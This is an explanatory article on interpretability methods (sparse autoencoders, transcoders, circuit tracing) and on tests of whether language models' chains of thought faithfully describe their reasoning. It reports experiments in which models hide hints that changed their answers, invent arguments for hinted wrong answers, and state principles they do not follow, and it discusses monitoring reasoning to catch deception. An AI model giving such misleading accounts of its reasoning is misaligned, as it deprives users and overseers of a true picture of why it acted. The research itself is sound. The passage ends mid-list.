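# Feature-level attribution and the faithfulness of AI models' explanations

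## What a language model computes and what it says about it

Feature-level attribution is a family of methods for tracing how a language model arrived at a particular output. A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with settings learned from text. It answers questions by predicting what text should come next. Attribution methods pick out internal units that people can name, such as "coffee" or "Texas", and estimate how much each unit contributed to the output.

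The model's own explanation is a second source of evidence about the same answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they will explain an answer afterwards if a user asks. Such an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be fluent and right about geography or medicine but still wrong about that process.

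### One forward pass, one token

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on an open model built to run on consumer hardware, describes a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens. That model turns each input token into a vector of 6,656 numbers and passes these vectors through 52 layers in turn. The vector at a given token and layer is called an activation, and it represents the model's state at that point.

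Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens. For every token, it computes a set of weights over the text so far, then mixes in information from the tokens with high weights. In the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", attention carries information about "Dallas" to the word "is", where the model makes its prediction. The MLP block then works on each token's vector separately. It maps the vector to a larger set of units called neurons (19,968 per layer in Muse Glimmer), applies a simple nonlinear function, and turns the result back into a vector of 6,656 numbers.

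Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the blocks contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. (A transformer is the type of network described here, and nearly all leading language models are transformers.) The additive form is convenient for attribution, because one can take a sum apart and ask how much each term put in.

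After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The whole computation from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. A program then picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred forward passes.

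Some large models depart from this plain design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes modules that predict several tokens ahead, and MLP blocks split into "experts", so that only 49 billion of the larger model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for a given token. The models' layers also remix a widened residual stream, whereas standard layers only add to the stream. These details matter a lot for building a tracing tool, but much less for the difference between what a model computes and the text it produces.

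### Text the model writes and reads back

The right continuation of the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is "Austin". A person would probably get there by first identifying the state as Texas. A model might do the same within one forward pass, with middle layers representing Texas and later layers using that to look up the capital, or it might have memorised the sentence. Either way, the only visible output is "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this prompt and describes such intermediate steps as reasoning the model does "in its head", without writing it out.

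Now suppose the model writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before giving its final answer. Text that a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought. Once written, this output also becomes input, so every later pass can draw on the token "Texas".

Writing tokens and reading them back lets a model use results from late layers in earlier ones, which it can't do in a single pass. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention can fetch information from previous tokens, but at layer 20 it can fetch only what those tokens' vectors contained when they reached layer 20. If a result first appears near the last layer, almost no layers are left to use it, and earlier layers can use it only after the model writes it out as a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any sufficiently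 long chain of serial steps in a transformer must go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR likewise prefers to treat the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for getting the task done than as a narrative about the model's reasoning.

A chain of thought can carry part of the computation, but it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues separate tasks on which a model needs to think out loud from tasks on which it merely tends to. The Dallas question surely belongs to the second group for any capable model. The model's activations may already determine "Austin" before it writes "Texas", in which case the written steps rationalise an answer it has already computed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes this possibility from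 cases where the answer depends on the text. The two kinds of chain can be word for word the same, so reasoning that appears before an answer doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

A model gives an after-the-fact explanation when, for example, it has already answered "Austin" and a user asks how it got there. The model writes, "I recalled that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin." This text cannot have contributed to the answer, because the answer came first. New forward passes produce the explanation, and like any others, they predict likely next tokens given the conversation so far.

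Those new passes can use attention to read the vectors at earlier tokens, including the ones that produced "Austin", so a model could in principle report on its earlier state. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. The model could produce the same sentence just from knowing how people ordinarily explain such things, without using any information about its earlier state.

### Why overseers want to trust the text

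Developers and auditors who need to catch a model misbehaving have reason to hope that its reasoning text is reliable, because it is in human language and they can read it without special equipment. The AI developer Anthropic has pointed out that a chain of thought can contain things that the final answer leaves out, which can help researchers spot deception. An automated monitor can also read the chain of thought and flag suspicious passages for a person to review, or block the model's action.

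Researchers well beyond AI safety now treat chains of thought as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the reasoning text reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would look for the wrong fault.

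One reply to them, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), objects that this is the wrong standard. A transformer's computation is spread over a great many units, so any explanation in sentences has to compress and select, and omitting something is not the same as misrepresenting it. This seems right about omissions, but it doesn't apply to the cyclist example, where the text is false about the one thing the engineers needed to know.

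*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without writing any reasoning down, which casts doubt on how long monitoring written reasoning will remain useful. Its results suggest, however, that developers may be able to preserve monitorability through training. If the text lacks the information needed to predict what the model will do, that information would have to come from the activations.

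### Neurons, features and their labels

A developer, or anyone running an open model, can easily print out every activation, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. A few neurons in language models each stand for one thing, but most seem not to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

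The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in very small networks. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing each concept as a direction in the space of activations, rather than as a single neuron, and letting the directions overlap a little.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and only two dimensions. Each colour has an arrow of length one, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. Red is $(1, 0)$, green is $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and blue is $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The test for a colour is the dot product of the current vector with that colour's arrow, where negative results count as zero.

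- If only red is present, the vector is $(1, 0)$. The readings are 1 for red and 0 for the others, which is correct.
- If red and green are both present, the vector is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. Red and green each read ½ and blue reads 0, so the colours are right but the strengths are wrong.
- If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. This suits language, since most sentences have nothing to do with any given topic, such as coffee or bridges. A space with thousands of dimensions instead of two also has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular and so barely interfere with each other. The toy case also shows why individual neurons are hard to read. The first number in the vector is 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue, so on its own it doesn't stand for any one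 colour.

What researchers look for instead are features. A feature is a learned direction or unit in the activations that tends to switch on for one recognisable concept. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second and separate network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few active features at a time. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder first computes how active each feature is for a given activation $x$:

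$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. Training adjusts all of these values to make the following quantity small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for this sparsity. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is enough to be useful, but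 no feature describes the sizeable remainder. Attribution methods often rely on a related network, the transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the MLP layers compute.

These features don't come with names, so researchers name each one by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two simple examples. A feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" evidently relates to mathematics, and one that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" relates to typos. Because an autoencoder can have thousands to millions of features, researchers now mostly use another language model to read the texts and propose a short description.

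Feature 9463 in layer 18 of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 has the machine-written label "mentions of coffee and related terms". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran a passage about a café through the model. The feature was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on the coffee words in German and Japanese translations. It missed "portafilter" and "ristretto", but the label is still decent. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also activates on "coffin". It seems to respond to the letters "coff", so anyone who relied on its label would misread any trace in which it appeared.

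A label is best treated as a hypothesis, and there is no set of correct labels to check it against. Kim and colleagues point out that language models now both write the labels and grade them. Even an accurate label may not identify a single feature, because many features can fit the same description, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) observes. A label obtained in this way also summarises only the inputs that activate a feature. Finding out how the feature affects the model's output requires changing the feature and observing the result.

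### When the words and the internals disagree

When people can inspect both a model's words and its internals, what does each show, and which should they believe if the two conflict?

Suppose a model's explanation of its answer goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but a trace of the forward pass that produced "Austin" shows no Texas feature. The explanation may be false, and the model may have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. But it is also possible that the autoencoder never learned a Texas feature, that the feature is in the trace under a misleading label, or that the Texas step happened in the part of the activation that the features fail to reconstruct. A trace that does contain a Texas feature supports the explanation only if that feature affected the answer, since a model can write the standard explanation whether or not it did.

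## What makes an explanation faithful, and how behaviour tests it

We can't say that a trace conflicts with an explanation until we define what makes an explanation faithful. Researchers use "faithful" for several different properties. In most of their tests, they change the question or the reasoning text and see what happens to the answer, without looking inside the model.

### Faithful or merely convincing

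Much of the later work takes its definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

One example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge reads the prediction along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows what the prediction was actually based on. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about that basis may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

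Careful reading can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

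Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation in sentences has to compress the model's computation, so it will misdescribe that computation for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers kept refuting explanation methods by finding such inputs, and that every method fails by this standard. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

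### Four properties that share a name

Grading faithfulness requires knowing what the scale measures. In work on language models, people may call a text faithful because:

- it names the factors that changed the answer;
- the model used the text in reaching the answer;
- it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs; or
- it matches the steps that the model carried out internally.

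A model's stated reasoning can easily differ from what produced its answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and adds that a Stanford professor thinks it is Houston. The model writes, "Dallas is in Texas. Houston is the largest city in Texas and was once its capital, so the answer is Houston." When the user leaves out the professor, the model answers "Austin". The explanation omits the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

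Suppose an experimenter keeps the professor's opinion in the prompt but deletes the written reasoning, and the model goes back to "Austin". Then the model did use the reasoning. But an observer who took that reasoning at face value would expect "Houston" even without the professor, so it is a bad guide to the model's behaviour. It is unclear whether the written reasoning matches the model's internal steps. The model may well have represented Texas, and it may or may not have used anything about Houston's size or history.

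If a model still answers "Austin" to the ordinary Dallas question after an experimenter deletes its reasoning, it didn't need the text, but the text could still correctly describe what happened inside a single forward pass. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes the general point that reasoning can be faithful even if it was written after the conclusion was settled, and that writing it beforehand doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

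### Planted hints

Hint experiments test whether a model's chain of thought mentions a factor that changed its answer. An experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint was probably responsible, and the chain of thought should mention it.

Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in April 2025, on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were innocuous, such as a professor's opinion, and others were more worrying, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and giving it the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. For the more worrying group that included the unauthorised-access message, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for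 R1. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In one experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. Instead, they often made up an argument for the wrong answer.

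Newer results show higher rates of acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. When they switched, their chains of thought acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). R1's rate rose from 39% in the earlier study to 74.8%. Young suggests three reasons for the increase: the newer hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the newer judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement.

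The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on how each chain is judged, usually by another language model. Young used two methods. The first asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three models. The overall rate was 69.7% with Claude and 82.6% with the phrase search and panel. For the professor hints alone, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

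This is partly a disagreement about what counts as faithful. A model might mention the professor's opinion in its chain of thought, say it will check it, and then argue for the professor's option on other grounds. That chain would pass a phrase search, but it isn't obvious that it should count as faithful.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but the gap may also exist because answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. A user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

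The "one time in four" figure was found for one model in early 2025 and does not give the rate for language models in general. But even the best model in the newer study left out the hint in about a tenth of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

### True but incomplete

An explanation is complete if it includes everything that mattered to the answer. In the Houston example, every sentence about Texas could be true, but the explanation would still be incomplete because it omits the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* distinguishes omission from misrepresentation, and argues that hint experiments mostly detect incompleteness, which researchers then report as unfaithfulness.

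Its experiments ran other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. One replaced the whole chain with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the model had been using text that the hint test classed as unfaithful. Another sampled many chains for the same question. With a professor's hint, Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a line of metadata or a black square beside an option, extra attempts barely raised this chance for any of the small models.

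The most informative experiment splits the hint's effect in two. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain of thought $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint added, and $c_h$ the chain that the model writes when it sees the hint. Averaging over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

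The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the original question is kept but the reasoning is replaced with the reasoning that the hint produced. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on every task. The hint therefore changed the answer by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned it.

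This is good evidence that such chains are more than decoration, but it doesn't make them good explanations. Someone reading the Houston text still wouldn't learn about the professor, and sampling 16 chains helps an auditor who can rerun the model but not a reader who has only one chain. The judge that decided whether chains mentioned the hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, the results from the other faithfulness tests held up on a stricter set of chains that contained none of the hint's words.

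### Contradictions nobody planted

Hints are artificial, since few users put answer keys in their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on questions without hints. They asked models whether X is larger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. They filtered out ambiguous pairs, so that answering "yes" to both questions or "no" to both would be a contradiction.

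One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example the paper prints, the model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example, it reasoned that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but they are inconsistent, because the first depends on a comparison that would be meaningless if the second were true.

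The full test had 4,834 pairs. To count a pair as unfaithful, Arcuschin and colleagues required that:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5% across all questions of that type; and
- the question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

The rates ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. R1 had a rate of 0.37%. When the researchers gave the eight models with the lowest rates many more attempts at each question, about three quarters of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful. Chance therefore explains some of the cases, but probably not most.

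Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted three quarters of the hints in Anthropic's experiment but did almost perfectly on the paired questions. These results are compatible because the paired questions detect only contradictions between a model's answers. A model could answer consistently and still give reasons that had nothing to do with its answers, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

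### Editing the reasoning

To test directly whether a model uses what it writes, experimenters change the text and see whether the answer changes too. Planted hints and paired questions don't show this use directly.

The simplest edit is to cut the reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* did this after each sentence and recorded the model's answer at that point. If the answer has stopped changing, the model presumably wrote the rest of the reasoning after its answer was fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to several families of reasoning models. The models typically went from changing guesses to a stable answer in one step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left the probability of the answer unchanged. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost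 no loss in performance. A single chain can therefore mix steps that the model used with steps that made no difference to the answer.

A model can follow incorrect reasoning even when it doesn't need written reasoning to reach its answer, so deleting the reasoning and replacing it test different things. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), deleting the chain of thought changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Substituting incorrect reasoning changed more, including over half of every model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, where reasoning contributed least to accuracy.

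Difficulty also matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought, introduced an error into one step (changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, an older open model from Google.

| Task | Accuracy without edits | Continuations that carried the error into the answer |
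|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had edited the maths problems differently from the rest, so they ran a control in which they also changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems. In that control, 64.5% of the errors carried through to the answer. Whether an error carries through seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model.

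They conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. That goes a bit beyond the evidence, because an unchanged answer has other possible causes. The model might have noticed the error and silently corrected it. The share of recoveries that the judge classed as ignoring the error, rather than correcting it, ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. The model might also have got what it needed from elsewhere in the chain. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives this explanation for why altering or deleting single steps, even important ones, didn't produce clear results in its own experiments.

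von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, provide further reason for caution. They made seven kinds of edit to the chains of nine reasoning models, from false mathematical facts to stray paragraphs of Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". A model that stops to question an inserted error has clearly made use of the text, even though its answer stays the same. Curiously, one of the more damaging edits was a paraphrase that kept the content. It removed the expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell. Part of what the text does for the model evidently lies in wording that a human reader would skim past.

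A changed answer is better evidence, especially when the experimenter has predicted which wrong answer should appear. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) built puzzles from invented facts, so they knew which new answer should follow from replacing a stated step. Editing the text produced that answer 88.2% of the time in Qwen3-4B. Replacing only the model's activations at the same words, with the text unchanged, produced it 76.9% of the time. They infer that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps. Some of the difference may come from the replacement method, since applying it to the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. The puzzles were also artificial and the models very small by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

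Most of these experiments measure only the effect on the final answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead remove each reasoning step in turn and measure how the probability of every later step changes. They then fit a linear model to the results to score each step's influence on each later one. These scores can identify a step that affects the answer only through another step. The method still measures only how text affects text, and the researchers deliberately leave the internal mechanism aside.

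### Predicting the model from its explanation

A less strict test is whether an explanation contains any useful information about the model. If a model's explanation for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, someone who reads it should be better at guessing the model's diagnosis for a younger patient.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measurement. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar question and guesses what the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the score is

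$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The score is the fraction of the possible improvement in the predictor's accuracy that the explanations produce. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the predictor has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%. A negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as medical diagnosis, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%.

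Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, also led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The model didn't follow the rule it gave, and its answer changed because of the victims' sex, which the explanation left out.

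It is less clear how much of the gain reflects knowledge of the specific model being explained. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. Mayne and colleagues see the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but explanations from a model with no access to the first one's internals gave about nine tenths of the benefit.

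Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with smaller models answering questions about Wikipedia passages. Chains of thought raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, and after-the-fact explanations by only 3 to 4. A template that quoted the most influential sentence of the passage raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but when a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence fluently, the gain was only about 2. One Llama model's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18. Much of the benefit therefore evidently came from information about the passage, such as the fact that it didn't contain the answer, which would help predict any competent reader's answers.

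Mayne and colleagues argue that their predictive test will stay useful while hint experiments stop working, because better models will no longer follow hints. The open models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs. The larger drawback of the predictive test is that it gives an average, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, so an overseer worried about rare but serious deception wouldn't learn much from a good score.

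### Measures that rank explanations differently

Work on a simpler kind of explanation suggests that these tests do not all measure one underlying quantity, so refining them may not make them agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that pick out or score the parts of an input that mattered most. It shows that any two of three accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

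Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its prediction on input $x$. For an explanation that selects a set of words $R$, two of the measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

A faithful selection should have low sufficiency, since the selected words alone should support the prediction. It should have high comprehensiveness, since the prediction should suffer without them. The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every part of the input a numerical weight $\phi_i$. It compares the change in score that the weights predict with the change that actually occurs when one perturbs the input by $I$:

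$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\right)^2\right]$$

A small invented case shows how the first two can clash. A model reads the phrase "not just terrible" in a film review and gives a probability of 0.9 that the review is negative. Suppose it gives the following probabilities for parts of the phrase:

- "terrible" alone, 0.9
- "just" alone, 0.5
- "not just", 0.5
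- "not terrible", 0.2

One explanation selects "terrible" and another selects "just". "Terrible" is more faithful by sufficiency, where lower is better (0 versus 0.4), but "just" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, where higher is better (0.7 versus 0.4). Both results are correct, because "terrible" alone is enough to produce the prediction, while removing "just" weakens it more.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is not a fully specified requirement, and that anyone who applies it has to decide what the explanation claims and justify that choice for the setting. Their proof covers explanations that point to parts of the input, not chains of thought, but the experiments on reasoning text show much the same pattern, in that some chains fail the hint test but pass a deletion test. A report that a model's explanations are "80% faithful" therefore means little unless it names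 the test used.

### Where behaviour runs out

These tests can show that an explanation left something out, but not that it matches the model's internal steps. In the Houston example, removing the professor's opinion changes the answer, so the explanation omitted something that mattered. But at least two computations fit this result. The model might have adopted the professor's answer immediately and then generated reasons to support it. Or the professor's opinion might have made facts about Houston easier to retrieve, and the model then reasoned from those facts much as it described.

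Arcuschin and colleagues face the same ambiguity in their questions about the river and the salt flat. Gemini may lean towards "no" on such questions and construct an argument to fit, or reversing the question may change which facts it recalls. They think the first explanation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the models' biases in the activations before the reasoning began. This evidence comes from inside the model. The two processes can produce the same answers and text, so behaviour alone may not distinguish them.

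## How feature-level attribution traces a single answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to map a model's internal steps for one prompt and one output token. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, which contains the Dallas example, applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers first build a more readable copy of part of the model. They use the copy to calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, discard the minor contributions, and label what remains to make a map. Then they change some of these features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the map predicts.

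### Replacing the MLP blocks

A sparse autoencoder can show that a Texas feature was active at one layer and an Austin feature at a later one. It doesn't show whether the first led to the second, because the MLP blocks between them are nonlinear. A feature's effect on a block's output therefore depends on everything else in the activation.

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP block. It learns to produce the block's output from its input, using a few active features instead of thousands of neurons. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the output, scaled by how active the feature is, so its contribution is easy to calculate.

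Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in it takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but can add to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, an encoder computes how active that layer's features are:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves larger ones alone. A decoder then estimates the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by adding up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers contribute to it:

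$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training compares this estimate with the true MLP output $y^\ell$ and makes the following quantity small:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features in each, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains all the decoder weights of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researchers choose. As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

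The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also worked with a small 18-layer research model. Its largest transcoder has 10 million features, with 88 active on average, and an error of about 11.5%.

A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, produces shorter maps. Models often amplify the same information at layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder, which has separate features for each MLP block, represents this as a chain of near-duplicates. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer.

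The shorter map may also be less accurate. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and they then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer map can't show this interaction. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer transcoder gets the right result by different steps, which Ameisen and colleagues call a failure of mechanistic faithfulness.

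### An exact copy for one prompt

Substituting the transcoder for all of a model's MLP blocks produces a replacement model, which can run on any text. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't reliably show why the original gave a particular answer.

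The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which works for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values, and construct a copy that:

- uses the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks;
- keeps the attention weights fixed at the recorded values, along with the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors before each block; and
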